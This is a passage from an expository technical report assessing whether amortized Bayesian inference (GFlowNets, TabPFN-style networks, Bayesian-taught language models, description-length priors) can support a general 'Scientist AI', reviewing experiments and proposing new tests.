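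FlowRL trained a small extra network to estimate log Z for each problem. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy in mathematics was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned version. They also found that gradients (the signals that adjust the network) reached a million or more in 55 of the 421 training steps of a FlowRL run, but never exceeded 6.2 with GRPO or GFlowRL. They attribute this to the extra network having to learn a difficult quantity from scratch in a few hundred steps, while the pretrained model needs only small changes.

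Noise can replace the learned estimate of log Z because, when a network trains only on its own fresh samples, an error in log Z adds the same amount to every gap and pushes the probabilities of all objects in the same direction. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, they cannot all rise or fall together, so the pushes cancel out on average and only add noise to training. Replacing the learned network with noise therefore doesn't show that Z is irrelevant. In a synthetic test with three separate peaks, FlowRL failed to find the peaks with either version.

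GFlowRL estimates log Z from the responses to each problem, without training a separate network. In the wet-grass example, rain has a score of 5 and the untrained network gives it a probability of 0.5, which implies a Z of 5/0.5 = 10. The same calculation gives 8 for the sprinkler and 4 for the pipe. In a perfectly trained network, these values would be equal. GFlowRL averages their logarithms and uses the result as a reference point.

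This simpler method, GFlowRL, worked better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 40.92% in mathematics, compared with 35.63% for FlowRL and 32.48% for GRPO. In competitive programming, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 144 rating points higher with GFlowRL than with FlowRL. FlowRL failed to converge on a 235-billion-parameter model, but GFlowRL trained stably and reached 83.35%, compared with 82.40% for GRPO. That run lasted only 30 steps, so it is good evidence that the method can start working at this size but weak evidence about long training.

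Although the formula looks like Bayes' rule with the pretrained model as the prior, the verifier's reward is not a likelihood. It measures whether a response is correct, and a theory of why a bank failed has no answer key. Developers also choose β freely, and in a shorter experiment, values from 1 to 10 all gave an average accuracy between 37.2% and 38.2%. Those values define very different target distributions, so accuracy is weak evidence of whether a sampler gets its probabilities right.

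In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real posterior over texts. They searched for instructions that help a language model perform a task. Their prior was the probability that another language model would write the instruction, and their likelihood was the probability of the correct answers to a few training examples when the model followed it. On most tasks this likelihood was only weakly correlated with accuracy on new examples, so they replaced it with the number of training examples the model got right. The method searched well, averaging 78.7% on six classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the next best. It is less encouraging as a test of Bayesian inference, because the researchers abandoned the language model's own likelihood.

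### When the normalizer matters

A system can choose between theories using only the ratios of their scores, without computing the normalizing constant Z. For example, rain is five times as probable as a burst pipe whether their scores are 5 and 1 or 0.05 and 0.01. The system can also estimate the posterior predictive without Z, by sampling many theories in proportion to their scores and averaging their answers.

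But when each score is a prior times a likelihood, the sum of the scores, Z, is the total probability of the evidence. Scientists need this number to compare families of theories, and the Scientist AI would need a similar sum for each theory stated in plain English.

Take the theory that a bank was hiding losses. It leaves open how large the losses were, who knew and how depositors found out. To find the probability that it gives to the observed events, the system has to consider every way of filling in these details and add up the contributions:

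P(evidence | theory) = Σ P(details | theory) × P(evidence | theory, details)

The likelihood of the theory is thus the normalizer of a second sampling problem, whose objects are the details.

In the report's opening example, theory B gave the data a probability of 0.08, four times as much as theory A. Suppose three possible stories contribute 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 to this total. A sampler with noise in place of Z could still produce the stories in the right proportions, but it would not provide their sum, which the system needs to compare B with A. If the system missed the largest story, it would put the likelihood of B at 0.03, and the probability of harm would fall from 0.3 to 0.19.

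Sampling can also estimate the sum, but the accuracy depends on the method. The untrained wet-grass network implied Z values of 10, 8 and 4. Averaging their logarithms, as GFlowRL does, gives an estimate of about 7.5. This kind of average is too low unless the sampler is already perfect. The error is tolerable in GFlowRL, which uses the estimate only as a reference point. In a likelihood, the same error would penalize every theory whose details the sampler handles badly.

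Averaging the values themselves removes the bias: 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 8. But if the network proposed rain only once in 1,000 tries, most batches would contain no rain and give an estimate of about 3 for Z. The rare batch that included rain would give a far higher estimate. The average over all batches would still be correct, but the estimate from a single batch would usually be much too low.

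### Is the circular likelihood harmful?

In the 2025 proposal, the inference machine would estimate these likelihoods while training on theories that its own estimates help to select. This circularity need not be harmful. Self-play in Go is also circular, but the rules of the game determine who won, regardless of the program's own estimates.

Something similar holds if each theory is a program that a computer can run. The machine can then train on simulated outcomes, and the correct likelihood of a theory doesn't depend on how often the world model proposes it. The circularity affects only how much the machine trains on each theory.

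That can still slow learning. When the machine halved the likelihood of B in the opening example, B's share of the posterior fell from one third to one fifth. B would then supply 40% fewer training examples just when the machine needs more practice on it. Developers can counteract this by training the machine on unlikely theories more often than their share of the posterior would require. Hu and colleagues did something similar by mixing fresh samples with past attempts and samples from an altered version of the sampler.

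Plain English makes the problem harder. The sentence "the bank was hiding losses" does not specify how probable a run on the bank would be, so the machine has to estimate that probability, and no independent simulation can correct its estimate. The 2026 design has the same difficulty, because the Predictor scores the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor by removing inconsistencies between its estimates, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

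The results of *Latent Coherence* suggest that a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent of the seven models. The average gap between its direct answer and the one built from explanations was 0.08 in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Its average error against the exact answer was 0.34, about four times as large. Claude Opus 5.5 had a gap of 0.12 and an error of 0.38. Part of the error arises because some questions use words such as "usually" instead of numbers, but theories in plain English would have the same problem.

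Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign, since larger gaps between the direct answer and the one built from explanations went with larger errors in every model. But it doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash gave clearly inconsistent answers, the one built from explanations was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. Training that only pulled the two answers together could therefore make the better one worse.

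New observations can correct this circularity. If the machine underestimates how often banks with hidden losses suffer runs, its forecasts of later cases will be wrong, and training can use those outcomes to correct it. The circularity is therefore probably manageable in fields with frequent, reliable records. It is more dangerous for rare disasters, where the machine might never see an observation that would raise its estimate of an underestimated theory.

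### Theories the sampler never visits

A GFlowNet can stop sampling the most probable theory without this showing in the loss. Suppose the wet-grass network no longer samples rain, the most probable explanation. It samples the sprinkler with probability 2/3 and the burst pipe with probability 1/3, and it estimates Z as 3. Both theories satisfy the rule exactly, since 3 × 2/3 = 2 and 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the loss is zero on everything the network samples.

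In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and his co-authors compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. They concede that only trying every theory would guarantee success. They propose giving the system all known human theories as starting points, so that it at least considers everything scientists have already proposed.

This can work well when someone knows the missing theory. If the network gives rain a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then trains on it, the loss for rain is about 55, which is a strong signal to correct the mistake. Existing systems rely on similar help. Hu and colleagues put 50 worked solutions into the arithmetic model's store of past attempts before training. Cho and colleagues keep feeding their best instructions back into the search, because a GFlowNet tends to explore only a narrow region at a time.

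Training on theories that the network didn't sample itself again requires a good estimate of the normalizer Z, because errors in Z no longer cancel out. If Z were fixed at 3 and the network trained equally often on rain, the sprinkler and the pipe, it would settle on probabilities of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 instead of the correct 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. An estimate of Z that worked for GFlowRL's own samples might therefore fail on a library of human theories.

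The library would also be most useful for general theories. It might contain every published account of why banks fail, but not the details of how a particular bank hid its losses last spring. Those details determine the likelihood, and the system would have to find most of them itself.

In other cases the network cannot represent the right probabilities. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes a network that has to choose between two connections in a graph but cannot tell them apart. It gives the two resulting graphs equal probability whatever their scores, so showing it the graph it undersamples more often would not help. The paper's solution is to let the network use the order in which it built the graph. A language model should be less prone to this failure because it can read everything it has written so far.

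### An experiment with a known posterior

To test whether the circular likelihood works, researchers need theories that are stated in words but whose exact posterior can still be computed. Small causal graphs would do, because five variables allow only 29,281 graphs without loops, and a computer can score them all. Researchers could give the variables everyday names and describe each graph and its data in ordinary sentences. They could also add ten yes-or-no variables that the sentences never mention. The likelihood of each observation would then be a sum over the 1,024 combinations of values for these hidden variables, which a computer can still calculate exactly.

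Researchers would train three copies of the same sampler with equal computing budgets. The first would receive the exact score, the second would use likelihoods from a fixed language model, and the third would use an inference machine trained alongside it, as in the 2025 proposal. Because benchmark accuracy would not be enough to judge the samplers, the researchers would also compare how often each one draws each theory with the exact posterior, and each estimated likelihood with its true value.

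They should also introduce errors on purpose, for example by halving the machine's initial likelihoods for one family of graphs and leaving another family out of the starting theories. If the circular system recovers from both errors and keeps approaching the exact posterior as computing power grows, the central objection to the transfer view becomes much weaker. If it stops improving while the sampler with the exact score continues to improve, the failure comes from the circular system's score, as the domain-structure view predicts.

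Repeating the test with zero, five and ten hidden variables would show whether the error grows with the amount of unstated detail. *Latent Coherence* already has some of what this test needs, including exact answers and problems stated both in numbers and in words. Theories about banks or wars leave far more than ten things unstated, so it would be a bad sign for the Scientist AI if the error grew quickly between five and ten hidden variables.

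## Learning Bayesian prediction from many training problems

Training a GFlowNet requires a score for every theory, but networks can learn Bayesian prediction without scores by training on many example problems with known answers. Amortized inference has had its clearest successes with this method, in physics and in predictions from tables of data. Language models train in a similar way on text, which raises the question of whether they already approximate Bayesian prediction.

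### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

These networks train on *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

Take the simulated drug trials from earlier, in which 40% of patients recover in half of the trials and 70% recover in the other half. Among trials that begin with a recovery, 59% continue with a second one. A network that answers q after a first recovery therefore has an average loss of

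−0.59 log q − 0.41 log(1 − q)

This comes to 0.750 for q = 0.4, 0.703 for q = 0.7 and 0.677 for q = 0.59. No other value of q does better than 0.59, which is also the posterior predictive that Bayes' rule gives. The same holds for every record the network might see:

average loss = lowest possible loss + average distance from the posterior predictive

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any distribution of training problems, the posterior predictive is the only forecast with the lowest loss, except on records that have probability zero in training, where the loss does not constrain the network.

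Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress the practical advantage of training a network with log loss, which requires only a program that can generate data. Markov chain Monte Carlo, by contrast, has to calculate how probable the data are under each theory. Training the network avoids calculating this likelihood, which caused so much trouble for the Scientist AI.

The mix of training problems serves as the prior. If three quarters of the simulated trials used the better drug, the best answer after one recovery would be 0.65. Developers can train the network on extra trials that begin with a recovery without changing the best answer from 0.59, as long as they keep the mix of drugs among those trials the same.

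The theorem describes a network that minimizes the loss, and training may stop before reaching that minimum. A network that ignored the first patient and always answered 0.55 would have a loss of 0.680, only 0.003 above the minimum. A network can therefore have a loss close to the minimum when it has barely learned to use the evidence.

### Simulated signals and simulated tables

Simulation-based inference, which the epidemiologist used with simulated outbreaks, trains a network with the same loss to predict the simulator's parameters, so the network learns to approximate their posterior.

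Gravitational-wave astronomy has used this approach successfully. When two neutron stars merge, telescopes have to find the light before it fades, but conventional sampling can take hours or days to locate the source. In *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (2025), Maximilian Dax, Stephen Green and colleagues trained a network on simulated signals. It completes the full analysis in one second and locates the source about 30% more precisely than fast methods that rely on approximations. Physicists have good equations for the signal and a good description of the detector noise, so they can generate as many realistic training problems as they like. They also have a formula for the likelihood, which lets them check the network's samples.

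A prior-data fitted network (PFN) predicts new data points directly, without first inferring parameters. The best known is TabPFN, which works on tables, for example with one row per patient and one column per measurement. A program generates each training table by drawing a random causal graph with random functions, sending random noise through the graph, and recording the values at some of the nodes as columns. One column serves as the answer, and the network reads some rows with their answers and learns to predict the answers for the others. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it predicts the missing answers in a real table the same way, in a single pass.

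Müller and colleagues report that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN performs better in 5 seconds than any competing method after 4 hours of tuning. Other PFNs have been more than 200 times faster than earlier Bayesian methods on small datasets. Researchers have also trained related networks to infer causal graphs.

TabPFN also uses a prior that conventional samplers could not handle. As Hülskamp and colleagues explain, a table shows only some of the nodes in its graph, and no formula sums over the possibilities for the hidden ones. The Scientist AI needs the same kind of sum when a theory about a bank leaves most of the details open. TabPFN avoids computing it because the program fills in the hidden nodes at random every time it makes a table, and the network learns the average effect. This is encouraging for the transfer view, but the method requires theories that can generate data.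 A sentence such as "the bank was hiding losses" generates no data until a person or a model turns it into simulated events.

The choice of training tables also affects what the network can discover. In *SelectPFN*, Luo (2026) trained a PFN to report which columns of a table influence the answer. Some columns matter only in combination with another, as when a drug works only for carriers of a certain gene. When the generator did not explicitly emphasize such cases, the network detected 6% of these columns. After Luo added them to the generator, it detected 36%, and a larger network detected 52%.

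Luo also derived how much evidence the network needs to detect such a column. The amount grows roughly in proportion to log(1/ω), where ω is the weight the generator gives the relevant structures, so lowering the weight from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 about triples the evidence needed. A good average score on the training distribution does not guarantee good performance in any particular world, and a generator is likely to produce rare disasters too seldom.

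### How close the networks come to the exact answer

Hülskamp and colleagues divide the error of a PFN in real use into three parts. *Context error* comes from having seen too little data. After one recovery, for example, even the exact answer of 0.59 differs from the drug's true recovery rate. *Amortization error* is the difference between the network's prediction and the exact posterior predictive. *Prior error* arises when real problems differ from the training problems. Training on synthetic problems directly targets only the amortization error.

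To measure that error, the team needed a prior that allowed conventional sampling. They kept the generator of TabICL, an open-source relative of TabPFN, for the input columns, but used a small random neural network to produce the yes-or-no answers. For each of 512 test problems, they ran 24 sampling chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 further steps, and pooled the results as a reference. The PFN came very close to the reference but was slightly worse.

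The remaining error was concentrated on a few inputs near the boundary between yes and no. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the error with 64 example rows, and over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. The error also became more noticeable as the data grew, and with 4,096 rows the PFN's forecast fell outside the range of all 24 chains on more than a third of inputs. But the PFN was almost perfectly calibrated when averaged over all inputs, so a calibration test would not have found the problem.

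In another test, the team multiplied the input values by 1.5, 2 or 3. The samplers could still estimate the exact posterior predictive, but the network had rarely trained on such large values. Its predictions moved steadily further from the reference as the inputs became more unusual. A general system may likewise do worse on unusual questions, which are the ones where people most want its opinion.

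### What more scale and more networks can do

For the priors that developers use in practice, no exact answers are available to check a network against. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained several copies of the same network from different random starts, on separate synthetic data, and compared their answers. The copies would all agree if each had learned the posterior predictive.

With more training tables, the part of the error that comes from limited data fell almost exactly as theory predicts, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tables. Disagreement between the copies also fell at first, but levelled off after about 10,000 tables. From there to the largest training sets, the share of cases in which two copies of a TabICL model chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the network six times larger, from 1.5 to 9 million parameters, lowered this share from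 7.5% to 5.9%. The result shows that unlimited practice problems are not enough to make training converge on one answer, although these networks are tiny by the standards of language models and much greater scale might still help.

Averaging the copies' predictions helps because their errors can cancel. If the correct probability is 0.6 and two networks output 0.5 and 0.7, their average is correct. In the experiments, averaging four to eight networks improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% over a typical single network, about as much as moving to the next larger network size. With full-size models of 27.5 million parameters, the average of eight beat a typical one of the eight on all 51 datasets of a standard benchmark.

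If both networks answer 0.7, though, averaging changes nothing, and their agreement looks reassuring even if both are wrong. Hülskamp and colleagues split the average amortization error of a group of networks into a part that averaging removes and a part that all members share. Disagreement between the networks reveals only the first part. To measure the shared part, they needed the long sampling runs, which are available only for priors simple enough to sample.

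### Problems that training could never have produced

Some real problems could have come from the training generator, even if it would have produced them more or less often. Others could not have come from it at all. Hülskamp and colleagues write λ for the share of the first kind:

real use = λ × (problems within the training prior) + (1 − λ) × (problems outside it)

The drug trials show two things that can go wrong outside the prior. The first is the earlier case, where a drug cures 50% of patients but the theories allow only 40% or 70%. Every individual record could still have come from training, so a posterior exists. That posterior assigns high probability to the false rate of 40%, and the network may approximate it perfectly.

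In the other, the doctors report that some patients "partly recovered", an outcome the generator never produces. Both theories give such a record a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no posterior. The network still returns a number, which depends on its architecture and on how it happened to generalize, but there is no correct value to compare it with.

Hülskamp and colleagues discuss experiments with simple regression problems, in which a transformer trained on only a few tasks behaves like Bayesian inference with a prior that includes only those tasks. With enough variety in training, it starts to solve tasks from the wider family, including ones it has never seen. This kind of generalization could also be useful in a general question-answering system, but the system's accuracy would then come from ordinary generalization, and the mathematical argument for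 trusting a Bayesian posterior would no longer apply.

TabPFN uses one prior and was trained on no medical or financial data, yet it predicts well on real tables from medicine, finance and many other fields. This counts against a strong form of the domain-structure view, that every field needs a prior written by its own experts.

The fields share a format, however. In each case, someone has already decided what counts as a row, which quantities to measure and which column to predict. The network processes a blood pressure and a loan amount the same way, as numbers in a grid, and its training assumes that the rows are independent samples from the same source. Of the five things that experts fix in a narrow model, the user of TabPFN still supplies the variables and the query. Hülskamp and colleagues found that copies of their network disagreed more on datasets outside the training prior. For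 these datasets, they used a collection of tables with grouped rows or changes over time. A question about why a bank failed is much further from the training prior, because the evidence consists of letters, rumours and accounts, and there is no column to predict.

### Are language models already approximate Bayesians?

A language model trains on log loss too, with the next word as the answer. The theorem therefore applies to it, with ordinary text as the distribution of problems. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, writes the ideal result as an average over hidden concepts z, such as the topic or the type of document:

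P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | z) P(z | text)

A perfectly trained language model would thus be a perfect Bayesian about text. Text covers almost every format people use, so the model would avoid TabPFN's main limitation. Bengio's earlier objection concerns whether the model's beliefs about text amount to beliefs about the world. Researchers can test separately whether real models come close to this ideal.

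One test uses the *martingale* property, which requires a Bayesian's forecast today to equal the average of the forecasts they might make tomorrow, weighted by probability. In the drug trials, the forecast before any patient is 0.55. After the first patient, it rises to 0.59 with probability 0.55 or falls to 0.50 with probability 0.45, so the weighted average is still 0.55. A forecaster who expects to become more optimistic should already be more optimistic. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports tests of language models for this property, which found violations.

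A related test changes the order of the evidence. If patients are independent, a recovery followed by a failure should lead to the same forecast as a failure followed by a recovery, but language models' answers depended on the order of the examples. Chlon, Sheaib and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, concluded that the models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders. A user who asks once, in one order, may therefore not get a Bayesian answer. Order usually does matter in ordinary text, so some of this sensitivity may be appropriate there but wrong for problems like this one.

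These results come from models that answered without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested what reasoning changes. The test used invented families of proteins with made-up names, so no model could know the answers from its training text. Each of five invented worlds had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities, and the model had to identify a protein by choosing experiments and updating its beliefs. A program calculated the exact posterior for comparison.

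Without reasoning, every model did badly, and the probability given to the correct protein ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the errors nearly disappeared, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, matched the exact Bayesian reasoner throughout.

A harder version had no formula for the likelihood. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and made up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it matched the reference again. Both models are now behind the frontier, so current ones should do at least as well.

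This is strong evidence that language models can carry out Bayesian updates, but the prompt described a complete narrow model in words. The experimenters specified the variables, theories, prior and likelihood, so the language model only had to do the calculation. In the terms of the 2025 design, they supplied the world model and tested an inference machine.

*Latent Coherence* helps separate these two abilities. On simple calculation problems that stated every number, the average gap between a model's direct answer and the one built from explanations was at most 0.055 in log-odds for all seven models, or a little over one percentage point near 50%. The gap grew most when models had to judge several linked claims from sources whose reliability was described only in words. It reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and a gap of 0.80 is about 19 percentage points near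 50%. On simpler fault-diagnosis problems that also used words for numbers, the same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.110. Stating every number did not always help with linked claims. Haiku's direct answers to those problems were still 0.22 higher, on average, than the ones built from explanations. The models seem to have more difficulty judging several connected claims together than turning "usually" into a number.

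Longer reasoning did not remove these gaps. The two most consistent models used 400–500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400–7,200. Some reasoning seems necessary for an accurate update, as the protein experiments show, but beyond that, model quality appears to matter more than reasoning length. The most consistent models had no special Bayesian training, which fits the direct-training view.

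A model's consistency also depends on whether its earlier answers are in the same chat. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case out of 30 for Gemma. The models could apply the rules to answers within a chat, but they did not draw on one fixed set of beliefs across chats. The Scientist AI would need such a set, because the argument for its safety relies on every answer coming from the same posterior.

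### Teaching with an exact Bayesian model

If ordinary training leaves gaps, developers can try to fill them by training the model on examples of correct inference. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It is then told which flight the user preferred, and has to work out the user's tastes from these choices. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to calculate the exact posterior after every round.

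The program chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved between the first round and the last. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, went from 40% to 42%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

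Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open models in two ways. One version of each learned from the flights the users actually preferred. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Trained on the users' true choices | 61% | 62% | 53% |
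| Trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations | 76% | 75% | 68% |

The models learned more from the educated guesses than from the correct answers. The log-loss theorem shows that correct answers are enough when data is unlimited, but this training set had only 10 conversations for each user, or 31,200 recommendations in total. A user's true choice is a noisy guide to what the evidence supported at the time, whereas the program's recommendation always follows from the evidence seen so far. Training on the program's recommendations probably made learning more efficient and left the eventual target almost the same.

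The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training set. Models that had learned from the Bayesian program on flights improved at recommending hotels and at shopping on a website with real products, a task for which an exact Bayesian model would be hard to write. A general model can therefore learn something from a narrow one that it can use on other tasks. But in all three tasks, a user with stable tastes chooses repeatedly from a short list, so this result gives little reason to expect that the same training would teach a model to weigh conflicting witnesses.

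In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the Gemma model trained with the Bayesian teacher agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. They could read approximate beliefs about the user's tastes from the middle layers of both models, and the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs were closer to the correct posterior. Copying these beliefs into the other model improved its recommendations, though not to the level of the Bayesian-taught model.

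The training thus seems to have given the model something like a posterior that it partly uses, not just a habit of picking plausible flights. The evidence is incomplete because no single layer or word position accounted for the whole effect. It also comes from a task with four preferences, where the researchers knew in advance which beliefs to look for.

Modern reasoning models might solve the flight task without any special training. The protein experiments do not settle this because their prompts stated the prior and the likelihood, whereas in the flight task a model has to infer that users have stable preferences and choose flights based on them. Asking the older models to reason step by step did not help them much. Repeating the flight task with current frontier models would be inexpensive and would show how much of the benefit of Bayesian teaching they already get without it.

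### Letting the world model write the practice problems

Exact Bayesian predictions are available as training targets only for small problems. The 2025 design for the Scientist AI would instead train on problems generated by its own world model. This would follow TabPFN's method, but with a learned problem generator instead of a hand-written one.

The log-loss theorem shows what this can achieve. With enough practice, the inference machine approaches the posterior predictive of the world model. Return to the question about harm, where theory A had a posterior of 2/3, theory B had 1/3, and the answer was 0.3. Suppose the world model has overlooked a third theory, C, which fits as well as B overall and implies a 90% chance of harm. With all three theories, the posterior would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the correct answer would be

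1/2 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.45

If the inference machine learned from 100 simulated cases that resemble this one, its estimate would typically differ from the world model's answer of 0.3 by about 0.05. With 10,000 cases the typical error would fall to 0.005, and with a million to 0.0005. The estimate would become more confident as it approached 0.3, but it would never get closer to 0.45. An ensemble would not help, because every member would learn from the same flawed simulations and converge on the same answer.

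More simulated practice reduces what Hülskamp and colleagues call the amortization error, but not the prior error. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, state more generally that a posterior is valid only if the prior and likelihood match the process that produced the data. Bengio and colleagues expect computing power to become the main limit once real data have identified the right theories. The example is consistent with that, but it suggests that identifying those theories from real data matters most, and simulation cannot substitute for that step.

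In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor can answer either directly or by averaging over the Explainer's statements. A disagreement between the two answers can reveal some of the amortization error. But if theory C is missing from both routes, both can return 0.3 and so show no disagreement.

Simulation is still valuable where the world model is good. It can produce situations for which hardly any records exist, such as simultaneous failures of several banks, and the system can practise on them as often as it needs to. Developers can train on any theory as much as they like if the question specifies the theory, as in "if the bank was hiding losses, how likely was a run?" But if the system has to infer the theory, oversampling it changes the prior, just as using more trials of the better drug changed the answer from 0.59 to 0.65.

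### A test that changes the format

Existing experiments leave open whether networks that learn Bayesian prediction can still do it when the format changes. Researchers could test this by collecting several dozen narrow models with exact posteriors, such as models for diagnosing machine faults, inferring a customer's tastes or weighing witness reports. They would train a current language model on the exact answers from most of these models and hold back the rest.

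The held-back problems should come in three sets, each less familiar than the last. The first would have new numbers in known tasks, and the second would have new tasks in known formats. The third would embed the same kind of mathematics in a format absent from training, such as a bundle of dated letters that contradict each other. Because the researchers would generate the letters from a known model, they could still calculate the exact posterior.

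Evaluating a model trained this way would require simple baselines. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses two good ones: a predictor that ignores the evidence and repeats the prior, and one that picks the explanation with the closest surface match to the evidence. The comparison should also include the same language model without the extra training, but with reasoning and code.

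If the trained model stayed close to the exact posterior on the letters and the untrained model did not, that would be the best evidence so far for the transfer view. If the untrained model did equally well, the direct-training view would be right that special training adds little. If the trained model was accurate on familiar formats but reverted to surface matching on the letters, that would support the domain-structure view.

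A second part of the experiment would test the learned generator. The researchers would remove one theory from the program that writes the practice problems and increase the number of problems from ten thousand to a hundred million. According to the theorem, the model's error against the full posterior will stop falling at a level they can calculate in advance. They could then add real records that the missing theory explains best and let the world model revise its theories. They would count how many records it needs before the practice problems include the missing theory and the error starts to fall again. If a few hundred are enough, the world model could reasonably write its own practice problems in fields with ordinary amounts of data. If it takes millions, this plan would fail for the rare harms that the Scientist AI is supposed to predict.

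## Replacing priors written by domain experts

More practice cannot correct a bad prior, so a general system needs a substitute for the knowledge that experts put into domain-specific priors. The two main candidates are a preference for theories with short descriptions and the output of a language model trained on text about the field.

### What an expert prior contains

Biologists know that most genes have only a few direct regulators. Suppose a gene has 200 candidate regulators. A biologist might give each one a 2% chance of being active, so that four are active on average. A prior that makes every combination equally likely gives each candidate a 50% chance, even though it looks more neutral. On average, 100 regulators would then be active, and the probability of ten or fewer would be less than 1 in 10^43.

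A better prior can improve detection without causing more false selections. When Luo gave more weight to variables that act only in combination, the network detected more of them, and its rate of false selections stayed the same.

For physical models, experts usually know a plausible range for each parameter. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) describes software that builds priors from published measurements. In a simplified example, the software combines six sources on the highest temperature at which maize can photosynthesize. The result is a bell curve centred on 40.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 3.2 °C and limits at 30 and 50 °C. This puts the probability of a value above 46 °C at about 4%, compared with 20% for a uniform prior over the same range. Most researchers still use uniform priors, because building better ones for a model with twenty parameters can take days of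 reading. Uniform priors lead to wider intervals and unstable estimates when data are scarce.

A uniform prior also depends on how someone writes the parameter. Suppose an infection lasts between 1 and 10 days. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the probability that it lasts more than 5 days is 56%. An epidemiologist might instead use the daily recovery rate, which then lies between 0.1 and 1. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the probability that the infection lasts more than 5 days is 11%.

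In chemistry, part of the prior consists of strict rules. In ordinary stable molecules, carbon forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one. For two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, these rules allow only ethanol and dimethyl ether. Without them, each of the 36 pairs of atoms could have a bond or not, which gives 2^36, or about 69 billion, diagrams. Many are duplicates, but a learner would still need data to exclude the structures that a chemist's rules already exclude.

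*HapBO* (2026) measured how much a little expert knowledge helps in a specialized neuroscience task, in which a program chooses the next measurement. When a language model turned one informative sentence from a human expert into a prior, the program matched the standard method's final performance with less than half the measurements. The prior that the language model produced without the sentence gave no improvement.

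### A prior from description length

Halving a theory's weight for every extra bit, as in the 2025 design, needs no expert and works in every field, but description lengths vary between languages. The *invariance theorem*, which dates from the 1960s, limits how much:

K_V(T) ≤ K_U(T) + c

Here K_U(T) and K_V(T) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of theory T in languages U and V, and c is a constant that does not depend on T. Both languages must be able to express every computation, as ordinary programming languages can. The theorem holds because putting an interpreter for U, written in V, in front of any description in U gives a description in V, so c is the length of the interpreter. Translation in the other direction has its own constant.

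These constants can be large. Even a 125-character interpreter takes 1,000 bits, enough to change a theory's weight by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301.

Much smaller differences can matter. In the opening example, theory B took 13 bits and the probability of harm was 0.3. Suppose B takes only 9 bits in another language, while A still takes 10. The prior now favours B by 2 to 1, and the data, which favour B by 4 to 1, raise this to 8 to 1:

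P(harm | data) = 1/9 × 0.1 + 8/9 × 0.7 = 0.63

A difference of four bits, or half of one typed character, has more than doubled the probability of harm. Such a difference can arise just because the language has a short word for something B relies on. For example, a theory of fraud is shorter in a language that has a word for fraud than in one where fraud must be defined in terms of beliefs and payments.

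A developer could average the two languages' priors with equal weight, which would put the probability of harm at 0.53. But then someone has to choose which languages to include and how to weight them.

The choice of language also affects safety. Bengio and colleagues make a neutral prior a condition of their 2026 safety argument, and they acknowledge that someone could engineer a prior so that the system's answers lead to harm. One way to do this would be to choose a language that favours the desired theories, which might be hard to detect because every language favours some theories over others.

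### When data overrule the prior

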